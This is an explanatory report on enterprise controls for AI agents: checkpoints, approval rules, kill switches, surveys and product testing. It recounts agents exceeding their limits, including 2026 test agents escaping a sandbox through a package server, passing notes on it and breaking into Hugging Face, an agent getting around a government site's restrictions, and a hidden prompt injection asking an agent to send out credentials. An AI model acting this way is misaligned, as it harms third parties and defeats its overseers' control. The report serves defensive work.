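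| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt and checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what the user asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The prompt made the agents reveal less in their answers, but they still read nearly as much protected data. For one model, the researchers also tested having a second model review the agent's messages. That reviewer read the text only after the tools had returned data or made changes, so 58.6 per cent of those runs failed, compared with none for the checkpoint.

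The share of requests completed fell from 79.1 to 60.9 per cent, partly because the rules required the checkpoint to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. Only five tasks were ordinary requests that should have passed unchanged, and agents completed 90 per cent of the runs of those tasks. A buyer would most want to know how often such a checkpoint interferes with normal work, but five tasks are too few to show that.

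A few leaks got around the checkpoint without breaking any rule. In four runs, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual format. In another run, the agent searched on the hidden email field and reported how many records matched each guess. Each search was permitted, but the counts together revealed part of the hidden information.

### Writing the rules

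Before a checkpoint can enforce any rules, someone has to describe each system to it. The rules for the storage volume depend on reliably telling staging from production, and rules about returned data need a description of that data, which many tools do not provide. Millstone and colleagues cite a count of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers, of which only 234, about one in eight, declared the format of their output. For the rest, the company has to write the description itself and update it whenever the tool changes.

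Vendors offer rule templates in response. Sysdig supplies rules based on OWASP's list and starts customers in an alert mode, so they can see what a rule would have blocked before they enforce it. This is sensible because a badly written rule can stop a whole department's work. In alert mode, though, the product would only have reported the PocketOS deletion, not prevented it.

Templates work best for actions that are nearly always wrong, such as an agent deleting a production database. They help much less with the invoice agent's subscription renewal, which would pass any check on the payee and the amount. SentinelOne addresses this by comparing the agent's actions with the original request. To block the renewal this way, the software would have to infer, as the agent failed to, that "process the invoices" does not include renewing the service needed to process them.

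### Approval and delay

When a rule cannot determine whether to allow an action, the control can ask a person. This adds protection only if the person actually reviews the request. Microsoft's testers found approvers easy to wear down, and there can be many requests. If Uber's 10,000 daily sessions involve as many tool calls as its benchmark tasks, its agents make about 285,000 calls a day. Holding 1 per cent of them for approval would produce 2,850 requests a day, which would take more than 47 hours to review at a minute each.

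Spread over 7,200 computers, however, that is fewer than one request per developer every two days. HOL Guard, an open-source product in Agent Security Index's directory, pauses risky commands on the developer's own machine and asks the developer to approve them. This makes the workload manageable, but the developer wants the task finished and may have no more information than the agent about what a volume holds. It would be sensible to send routine questions to the developer and deletions in production to a colleague.

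Vendors try to limit approval requests by asking only about high-risk tools, as SentinelOne does, or by letting customers define exceptions, as Sysdig does. Millstone and colleagues recommend treating a rise in requests as a sign that the rules need revising. They also specify that the agent must not be able to read or forge an approval, and that an approval must apply only to the exact call the person reviewed, so that nothing can change between the approval and the action. Their test included holding calls but not approving them and letting them continue, so it did not measure how human approval affects safety or completed work.

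Automated checks can also be too slow. ADR takes 18.5 seconds on average to assess a task, twice as long as the PocketOS deletion took, and its sensor may not collect the session for up to an hour. A control can take that long only if it holds the action while it decides. To limit the delay, Uber puts fast pattern searches in the hook and leaves the slow analysis for later. Scanner vendors quote much shorter times, such as Lakera's target of 150 milliseconds, but those are for checking text. A lookup like the one in step 2 of the volume example adds a call to another system, but a delay of a few seconds would be acceptable before an irreversible deletion.

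### Kill switches

If a harmful action gets past the checks, a company can still try to stop the agent before it takes another. Straiker's *AI Agent Kill Switch* explains that a guardrail blocks one action, whereas a kill switch cuts off the agent's tools, suspends its session or takes it offline. A kill switch is useful because a blocked agent often keeps looking for another way to finish its task.

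CrowdStrike announced its kill switch on 3 November 2026 and called it available that day. According to the announcement, an administrator can terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from restarting and cut off its network access. But the announcement also says termination works "first at the Gateway, and soon on the endpoint". CrowdStrike's product page describes only cutting off chosen models and model providers at the gateway, with control by type of agent coming soon.

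An administrator who used this version against PocketOS's agent would have had to cut off Claude, or Anthropic altogether, which might also have stopped other agents that relied on the same model. The harness would then have received no further instructions from the model, as long as its traffic went through the gateway. A deletion request already on its way to Railway would still have gone through. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes the related point that powerful AI systems in general run across many machines and so cannot be shut off at a single point.

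Other vendors advertise more precise switches. JetStream Security says in *JetStream Releases ‘AI Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Individual Agents* that its switch can halt one agent in seconds while the others keep running. Even that might have been too slow for a deletion that took nine seconds, because somebody has to notice the problem first. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga says that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, compares the switch to an airbag, but an airbag deploys without waiting for an administrator.

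CrowdStrike presents human control as an advantage, and it sells a service in which its own analysts watch customers' agents around the clock. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* reports that a person can trigger Trust3 AI's kill switch, but that the switch can also act automatically when an agent's security score falls below a set level. Automatic shutdown removes the wait for a person to act but makes false alarms more disruptive. If Uber had shut down an agent at every ADR alert, about half of the shutdowns would have interrupted harmless work.

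Kill switches are better suited to harm that builds up over time. The leaks in NordLayer's case lasted three weeks, and the screenshot uploads at one software vendor lasted a week. In both cases, someone watching the agents could have prevented much of the damage by stopping them after the first day.

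## What did the agent intrusions of 2026 show about detection and containment?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Unlike the deletion at PocketOS, the intrusion harmed a company that had no involvement with the agents. Both companies have published accounts that show when each had a warning and what it did next.

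### Looking for the answers

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards its products use to block hacking requests, so that the results would show everything the models could do. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release took most of the actions that followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

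According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Many agents stopped trying to solve them and looked for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might host. The agents ran in a sandbox without direct internet access, but they could get software packages from Artifactory, an internal server that fetched files on their behalf. They used that server to get out of the sandbox.

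### Warnings from May to July

The first signs appeared outside hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training was working on a spreadsheet that referred to online files it could not open. It tried and failed to break into Artifactory to reach them. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found these notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as internet access that the rules did not allow.

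A scanner for prompt injection would have found little to flag in that note, because it doesn't try to override anyone's instructions. Tighter credentials would have helped somewhat more. Many agents shared one credential for Artifactory, and separate ones would have made it easier to trace each note to its author. But on 26 June, agents used another flaw to turn the shared credential into administrator access, and narrow permissions don't protect against flaws in the software that enforces them.

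On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert because something was searching OpenAI's research network for open connections. Responders traced the search to ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.

Two weeks before the intrusion, OpenAI had an alert and a largely correct explanation of it, so a better detection product would have added little. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems, so the alert may have looked like a test going well, which makes the decision easier to understand. OpenAI is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop a run, which suggests that the people on call had no clear rule to follow.

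The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which failed late on 4 July. Responders discovered the administrator access the next day. They took the server offline, removed the shared credential from new work and blocked the flawed functions. But the incident response leaders did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents regained internet access shortly after midnight UTC.

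This time OpenAI had acted on the signal, but it had repaired only particular flaws. The rebuilt server could still connect to the outside world, and the agents found another flaw that let them use that access. A separate firewall that allowed Artifactory to contact only a few package sources would have blocked most other destinations, whatever flaw the agents found. OpenAI has since begun restricting outgoing connections in this way. This control still depends on how carefully someone writes the list of approved sources, because an AI company might well include Hugging Face.

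### The intrusion of 11 to 13 July

On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent got out through Artifactory instead. OpenAI does not say whether anyone was notified of the block, and its report mentions no alert between the restart and 19 July.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. The next day, agents began uploading datasets designed to exploit flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process them. These datasets first caused the servers to disclose credentials and later to run the agents' commands. Within 13 hours of running code on one server, the agents had administrative access to several groups of servers. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

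*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the hacking tests, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

Action control might have stopped this on OpenAI's side. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews tool calls that need elevated permissions. OpenAI later tested this mode on a set of runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI also says that the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

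Both results come from OpenAI's own tests on an incident whose outcome it already knew, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for either system. Paging staff also doesn't ensure that they will stop the agents. In June, staff received an alert and let the agents continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule may matter more than the new monitor, because it would probably have stopped the run on 27 June.

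Hugging Face could not use action control, since it did not run the agents. A prompt scanner would not have helped either, because the malicious datasets attacked ordinary software, not a model. But a search for secrets could have found the 14 credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. Giving the credentials on its servers narrower permissions would also have limited the damage. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* points out that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed service credentials.

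Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the language models it uses to sort through its security data connected several signals into a warning. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team cut off network access. That was almost 58 hours after the servers first disclosed their credentials.

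Much of that time fell on a weekend. Hugging Face does not say when the first warning appeared, but it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". The change suggests that there was a delay before anyone read the warning.

During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers. A company whose detection product relies on a hosted model should check beforehand whether the provider's safeguards would block analysis of a real attack.

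### Disclosure before detection

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. The alert led to the discovery that agents were now attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors.

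On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. The companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, 24 days after the first alert.

The table applies five types of control to each stage.

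| Stage | Text scanning | Credential limits | Network limits | Action control | Ordinary intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May to 5 July: agents share notes and take over Artifactory | Little hostile text to find | Could trace notes to a run, but not repair the flaws | Could restrict where Artifactory connects | Could refuse requests unrelated to packages | Raised an alert on 27 June; the test continued |
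| OpenAI, 8 to 13 July: agents escape and attack Hugging Face | Could find credentials on the message board | Little help against credentials found elsewhere | Could block unapproved destinations | Would have flagged most dangerous actions, in OpenAI's later test | No alert reported |
| Hugging Face, 11 to 13 July: agents enter and spread | Could find users' credentials in public datasets | Could limit what each stolen credential opened | Could separate groups of servers | Not available, because OpenAI ran the agents | Detected the intrusion; staff cut off access |
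| OpenAI, 19 July: agents attack OpenAI's infrastructure | Little hostile text to find | Could reduce the secrets within reach | Could isolate Artifactory from other systems | Could block access to stored secrets | Raised an alert; staff began stopping tests that afternoon |

### Organisations that did not notice

Hugging Face detected its intruder, but several Indian organisations did not detect theirs. On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued a critical advisory about these intrusions. AI developers had told the agency that their agents, during research and evaluation, had got into the organisations' live systems and read business records, including personal data.

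CERT-In did not name anyone, but a senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company commented. In one case, agents using information from an American company reached the systems of an IT firm in Noida that had worked for that company. In another, agents found a company's passwords stored in plain text.

The agents exploited conventional weaknesses, using credentials they found in configuration files and public code, and cloud accounts with excessive permissions. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the advisory also describes agents finding and using the same exposed credential in separate operations. A company therefore has to replace an exposed credential, because copies may survive in its code history even after it deletes the file.

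The advisory covers cases that AI developers found in their own reviews, so it does not show that Indian companies never detect such access. A company that noticed an intruder and shut it out might never have learned that it was an agent. Still, the organisations in these cases did not notice the access at all. India already requires companies to report incidents within six hours of noticing them, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*, but the deadline has no effect if a company never notices the incident.

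A similar intrusion happened in Australia on 18 June, on a government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when the site blocked its access to some information. The agent got around the restrictions, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names (statement in ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026)).

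OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face incident. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, by emailing a public mailbox. Investigators are also looking into why the government's systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the site as dated and reports that the government now wants to move its data.

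The agent's exact method is not public, so it is hard to say which product would have stopped it. The agent needed the internet for its research, so blocking access was not an option. An action control at OpenAI could have stopped the agent when a website refused its request. Ordinary intrusion detection on the government's side might have caught a public statistics site writing unexpected files to an internal server.

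### How much applies to an ordinary company?

There is a good case that these incidents were unusual, since they happened mostly in AI laboratories' research and evaluation runs. OpenAI had told the ExploitGym agents to hack, deliberately removed safeguards and given some of them far more time to reason than its customers can buy. A company's invoice agent does a different job and usually runs on a released model with its protections switched on.

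In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that running ExploitGym with the instructions and harness from Codex could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. OpenAI does not publish that earlier level, so a customer cannot work out how often such behaviour would still occur. But a reduction that large makes the July intrusion a poor guide to how often an ordinary agent will do anything similar.

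The incidents are a better guide to the conditions that make agents misbehave. Of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board, 93 per cent had never been solved by any model. Companies also give agents impossible tasks, usually by accident. The invoice agent may have to match a payment to a document behind an expired link, much like the agent with the spreadsheet in May. Neither that agent's task nor the Australian agent's, which was to look up public spending, called for hacking, although both agents were running inside a laboratory.

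Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an agent is unlikely to do something criminal during a conversation. He says the risk rises sharply when someone gives it a long, difficult task and leaves it unsupervised.

The lesson about exposed credentials applies most directly to other companies, because exposed credentials endanger even those that run no agents. An agent inventory, an MCP gateway and a prompt scanner would not have protected the Noida firm, since the agents belonged to somebody else. It would have been more useful to search its code and settings for passwords, replace any it found and narrow its cloud accounts' permissions, all of which CERT-In recommends. CERT-In also advises companies with their own agents to give each run a short-lived identity with limited permissions.

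Open network routes matter for almost any agent. Suppose the invoice agent has no web access but can send attachments to a conversion service that opens links. The agent may then be able to reach the internet through that service, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory. A company that wants to contain an agent therefore has to check the network access of every service the agent can reach. CERT-In tells AI developers to limit agents' connections with network controls, and not to rely on instructions to the model, according to The Indian Express' *How rogue AI agents targeted Indian firms and accessed sensitive data*.

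Security vendors now use the incidents in their marketing. Korman asked on LinkedIn whether companies whose developers leave Codex running would "catch it if it started to hack Hugging Face", and he told ITPro that OpenAI had all the logs but caught none of it. His criticism is fair for the days of the intrusion but too harsh for June, when OpenAI's staff found out what the agents were doing. SecureLayer7, another security firm, has published a detailed technical analysis of the attack. In its own report, OpenAI recommends Codex's review mode to customers.

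Elastic, which sells intrusion detection software, matches each stage of the attack to rules that its customers can switch on today. Its claim that existing rules cover this kind of behaviour is plausible, because the agents' methods were mostly familiar and OpenAI's own monitoring tool did raise alerts. But Elastic chose the examples after the attack was public, and the matches don't show how many false alarms the rules would also raise. A buyer should also ask who would receive the alert on a Saturday, and whether that person could stop the agent without asking anyone.

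## Do companies have these controls, and can they tell whether the controls work?

Surveys from late 2025 and 2026 suggest that most companies with agents control them in some way, but only a minority can stop an agent while it is acting. Many security teams are more confident than their survey answers justify. Security vendors paid for most of these surveys, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

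### What companies report

In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an association that publishes security guidance, asked 418 IT and security professionals what their companies do when an agent exceeds its scope. Eleven per cent said their company automatically blocks the action, 38 per cent said a person must approve it, and 24 per cent said the company logs it. The association's announcement does not account for the other 27 per cent.

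The 11 per cent figure makes companies look more careless than they are, because an action waiting for approval hasn't happened either. About half of the companies stop the action, at least until someone approves it. They could stop the invoice agent from renewing the lapsed subscription, provided that something recognised the renewal as outside the agent's task. The survey question covers only actions already recognised as outside the task, although recognising them is the hardest part.

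Companies that only log such actions need someone to read the log soon afterwards. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the report on the same survey, 59 per cent of companies mostly monitor their agents periodically. If PocketOS had relied on a weekly review, it would have discovered the deletion days after its customers did.

A second survey covered agents' permissions. Cequence, which sells protection for applications and agents, paid the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) to question 202 technology leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Ninety-four per cent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33 per cent gave agents just the access their task required. So at least 61 per cent were confident but did not limit access this way.

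This inconsistency is real but milder than the headline suggests. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) splits the 94 per cent into 48.5 per cent who were "very" confident and 45.5 per cent who were only "somewhat" confident. Some confidence could be justified at the 38.1 per cent of organisations that gave agents broad access but reviewed it periodically, if the reviews are thorough. Confidence is much harder to justify at the nearly 11 per cent that gave each agent all the permissions of whoever deployed it, or the almost 9 per cent with no consistent process.

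The organisations were also slow to react. Only 34.2 per cent checked an agent's authority when it tried to act, and 32.2 per cent could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. Another 54.5 per cent needed hours and manual work. Some of these organisations were still evaluating agents, so their answers may describe plans more than experience.

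### What counts as an agent?

CrowdStrike opened the launch of Falcon Guardian in September with the example of a Fortune 500 customer that had approved 300 AI agents and then found 18,000 on its computers. *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reported that the 18,000 included common coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. CrowdStrike would not say how many of the other 17,700 were shadow agents.

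The two numbers may not count the same thing. According to CrowdStrike, Falcon Guardian lets a customer approve agents by type, while its discovery feature records where each agent runs and who uses it. If 9,000 developers each have the same two approved coding tools, discovery could find 18,000 agents where the company had approved two types. The inventory also lists "every running and dormant agent" (CrowdStrike, 2026), so it may include tools that someone installed and never used. CrowdStrike has not published enough detail to show how the customer counted its 300.

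Two smaller cases are easier to believe. One customer listed 150 agents, but CrowdStrike found over 500. Another had not approved any agent development, but CrowdStrike found more than 70 active agents. CrowdStrike also says its consultants have yet to meet an organisation with an accurate inventory, but companies that hire consultants to look for hidden AI probably have reason to suspect they have some.

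CrowdStrike also told investors that there are more than 90 agents for every human employee, but that figure is probably a count of software accounts rather than agents. The slide in its *Investor Briefing* (2026) cites an article about "non-human identities", a category that in IBM's *The practitioner’s guide to non‑human identities* covers service accounts, API keys, bots and connected devices as well as agents. At CrowdStrike's ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have only 200 employees, far fewer than a typical Fortune 500 company.

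Companies that count their own agents report much smaller numbers. In the Cequence survey, more than 43 per cent of organisations reported between six and 20 distinct active agents, and nearly 40 per cent reported more than 20. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) uses a broad definition of an agent, which includes plugins, no-code workflows and quick internal scripts that begin to make decisions.

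To use its inventory, a company should count types of agent, installed copies and accounts separately. The invoice agent needs only one approval as a product, but if 40 copies are installed, a payment credential might leak from any of them. Andrew Obadiaru, security chief at the testing firm Cobalt, told Columbus that companies should identify their agents first and then map each one to its effective permissions. Mapping permissions matters more than counting agents, because one forgotten agent with access to payments is more dangerous than a thousand unused coding assistants.

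### How far to trust the surveys

Token Security, which sells tools to find agents and limit their access, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's survey of 418 people and helped write the questions. The Alliance analysed the answers. Zenity sponsored another Alliance survey, with 445 responses, described in *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Aembit, which manages identities for software, sponsored a third, with 228 responses, and helped write it, according to the Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human*.

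The surveys' most prominent findings tend to support what their sponsors sell. Token's survey found that companies had agents they didn't know about, Aembit's found that companies struggle to tell agents from people, and Cequence's found that few companies check an action as it happens. These findings can still be true, but a vendor with a different product, such as sandboxes, would have asked different questions.

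Two other surveys had no security vendor behind them. Columbus reports that the news site VentureBeat surveyed 116 companies in July 2026 and found that 18 per cent isolate their riskiest agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, and 21 per cent said their organisation had a mature system for governing agents. Deloitte sells governance advice, so it has a commercial interest too, though not in any particular product.

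| Survey and sponsor | When | Respondents | A finding about controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | 58% take five hours or more to detect and respond to an incident |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Aembit | January 2026 | 228 | 22% apply access controls to agents very consistently |
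| EMA for Cequence | Reported in August 2026 | 202 | 33% give agents only the access their task requires |
| VentureBeat | July 2026 | 116 | 18% isolate their riskiest agents |
| Deloitte | 2026 report | 3,235 | 21% have a mature system for governing agents |

Surveys define "incident" differently. In Token's survey, 65 per cent of respondents reported an incident in the past year, and all of them reported some business impact. EMA also found 65 per cent, but it had asked whether an agent had ever acted outside its intended scope. Only 29 per cent of EMA's respondents reported measurable impact, while 36 per cent caught the problem before it did material harm, according to TechInformed. The matching 65 per cent figures are a coincidence, because Token's survey implies that more than twice as many companies suffered harm as EMA's does.

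Zenity's survey gives a third figure for security incidents, 47 per cent. It also found that 53 per cent of organisations had agents that exceeded their permissions occasionally or sometimes. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agent Security Starts with Scope Control* (2026) illustrates such a violation with an agent that should only suggest vendors but emails one for a quote. A company would want to know about that, but it is too minor to be counted with a deleted production database.

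Publicity for the surveys simplifies the results further. The Cloud Security Alliance's headline says that 82 per cent of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but respondents said they had discovered previously unknown agents during the past year. Companies that search more carefully will discover more of them. Cequence announced that 31 per cent of agent pilots had been paused, discontinued or abandoned. According to TechInformed, the question was what had happened to most of a company's pilots that did not reach production, so the 31 per cent is a share of respondents, not of pilots.

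Respondents can also be wrong about their own companies. Nearly half of EMA's respondents lacked a reliable inventory of their agents, and they could not report what an agent did if they didn't know it existed. The surveys would therefore miss some incidents, while loose definitions inflate the number reported. The published results don't show which error is larger.

The samples are also small. Even if EMA had chosen its 202 respondents at random, the 33 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points. Nearly half the respondents worked at organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees, and 71 per cent worked at organisations based in North America, so the results may not apply well to a European bank or a very large manufacturer.

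### Findings that recur

Surveys with different sponsors and wordings most consistently found that companies react slowly. Token's survey found little automatic blocking, most of EMA's respondents could not contain an agent within minutes, and most of Zenity's took at least five hours. Companies this slow could not have relied on their response teams to interrupt a nine-second deletion.

Incomplete inventories are also a recurring problem. In Token's survey, 68 per cent of respondents claimed high visibility into their agents and 82 per cent had found agents they didn't know about, so at least half must have reported both. EMA found that 47 per cent lacked a reliable inventory, and CrowdStrike describes smaller cases of the same problem.

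Broad permissions are a third common problem, although people's answers depend on how the question is asked. Security Point Break (2026) reports that nearly three-quarters of Aembit's respondents said agents often get more access than they need. Almost all of EMA's respondents, however, were confident that their own agents did not. People may find it easier to see the problem in agents generally than in the ones they are responsible for.

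Old agents keep their access too. In Token's survey, only 21 per cent of companies had a formal process for retiring an agent, and 19 per cent were highly confident that they fully retired theirs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. If a company abandons a trial of the invoice agent without cancelling its payment token, anyone who finds the token can use it.

The surveys agree, but they are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. One association ran three of them, and all rely on self-reported answers. However, the incidents at PocketOS, Hugging Face and the Indian firms, which were not created to market a product, involved the same weaknesses.

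### Independent tests of commercial products

Surveys can show whether a company has bought a control, but not whether the control works. To learn that, a buyer would want a laboratory to test the products under the same conditions. Published plans for such tests are much easier to find than results.

In March, SecureIQLab (2026) released a test plan for commercial AI security products. Under the plan, products should control agents' actions as well as prompts and answers, and block threats including tool abuse and unsafe autonomous behaviour. This is a better starting point than a benchmark of only hostile prompts.

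NSS Labs has a more detailed method for products that operate outside the model or agent they protect. It measures eight areas, including how well a product resists prompt injection, prevents data theft, applies policies accurately, and secures tool calls, as well as the quality of its logs and its speed. The tests include hundreds of thousands of cases, some of which involve attempts to gain extra privileges or an agent misusing a tool. NSS Labs' lead partner is Keysight, which makes testing equipment.

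NSS Labs designs its test cases to "bypass, manipulate, exploit, or overwhelm" the products, so the cases mostly resemble attacks. A high score would be useful evidence about the hijacked invoice agent but might be of little use for judging the subscription renewal. Neither laboratory's plan ranks products. A vendor that advertises a result from either laboratory should be able to supply the full report, including the version and settings the laboratory tested.

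Until such reports are common, buyers mostly see demonstrations. At its September conference, CrowdStrike showed a Claude Code agent following a link to a page with a hidden instruction to send out its Amazon credentials. CrowdStrike's sensor blocked the attempt, and a search then found 12 agents that had used the same malicious skill, Columbus reports. The demonstration shows that the product can stop that attack, but it included no harmless tasks and no failures, so buyers can't tell from it how often the product would stop other attacks or how much ordinary work it would interrupt.

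There is also no good evidence yet on whether companies with stricter technical controls have fewer incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford laboratory on trustworthy AI, said in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* that no large long-term studies compare these companies with those that rely on broader governance. He expects specific controls to help, as multi-factor login did in ordinary security. Because he co-founded a company that sells AI security, his statement that these studies don't exist is more persuasive than his prediction that controls will help.

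### A test on the buyer's own agents

A company can answer much of this itself by running its agents with and without the product. To test the invoice agent, it would need a copy of the payment system, some ordinary invoices, and cases where the agent should refuse or ask. Those cases should include attacks, such as a forged invoice or an email with new bank details, and problems that involve no attacker, such as a duplicate invoice from a real vendor or the lapsed subscription.

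The first measure is the harm that the product prevents:

harm prevented = 1 − (harmful results with the product ÷ harmful results without it)

Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment in 40 of 60 harmful cases without the product and in six with it. The product has then prevented 85 per cent of the wrong payments. The company needs to test the agent without the product too, because otherwise it could credit the product with stopping cases the agent would have refused anyway.

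The company should count completed harmless tasks in the same way. If the agent completes 285 of 300 ordinary invoices without the product and 270 with it, the product lowers the completion rate by five percentage points, from 95% to 90%. The company can't get this number from a vendor's false-positive rate, because one false alarm can stop a task that needs ten tool calls.

Coverage is the share of the company's agents, and of their routes to other systems, that the product can control. If the product covers eight of the company's ten agents that can make payments, and harm is equally likely at each, the 85 per cent falls to 68 per cent across the company. A cheaper product that prevents less but covers every agent could be the better purchase.

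Any measure of delay has to include both the time the product adds to each harmless action and the time it takes to respond to a harmful one. A product that adds half a second to each action may be fine for processing invoices but too slow for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls.

The company should take its results from the payment system, not the product's dashboard, because money may have moved even if the dashboard shows a blocked call. OpenAI similarly advises companies to follow each test through to the affected system. In its guide's example, a coding agent reads an instruction to install unapproved software and disable a security test. Even if the agent tries to comply, the company's test succeeds if the repository's own rules keep the change out of production.

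OpenAI also wants companies to check that cancelling an agent's access stops all its work, including work it has already passed to other agents. To test the invoice agent, someone could cancel its access halfway through a batch of payments and see whether the rest go out. Repeating the harmful cases with the scanner switched off is also useful, because a sharp rise in losses would mean the company depends on the scanner more than one would expect from its permissions.

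If none of 60 harmful test cases succeeds, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 cases without a failure. Each case also needs several runs, because the same agent can behave differently each time.

To keep test results up to date, Nancy Wang, technology chief at the password company 1Password, recommends running a set of attacks automatically whenever a model, prompt or agent changes, and having people investigate only the differences. She would test agents with sensitive access continuously and only a sample of the others, Help Net Security reports. This is sensible for most companies because they lack the resources to test every coding assistant as thoroughly as an agent that makes payments.

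### What official bodies ask for

NIST has begun an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has summarised the responses to its request for information about agent security. OpenAI cites both as part of the effort to extend existing security frameworks to agents. Neither is a finished standard that a company could follow or an auditor could check against. NIST does not regulate private companies, so even its finished standards bind them only where a law or contract requires it.

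NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, are both finished. Organisations that follow them assign responsibility and document their risks. According to Help Net Security, neither covers the specific controls that agents need, such as checking the values in a tool call, logging prompt injections or testing whether a group of agents stays contained. A company could follow both without limiting which accounts its invoice agent can pay.

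National cyber agencies have given more practical advice. The post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends fixed limits outside the model, and India's CERT-In recommends short-lived identities and network restrictions for agents. A company can ignore this advice without breaking any rule about agents, but it would have trouble explaining that decision after an incident.

India's six-hour deadline for reporting incidents, by contrast, is binding. Many companies would struggle to give much detail in their reports. In EMA's survey, 46 per cent of organisations could not easily produce a complete record of a particular agent's actions over the previous 30 days.
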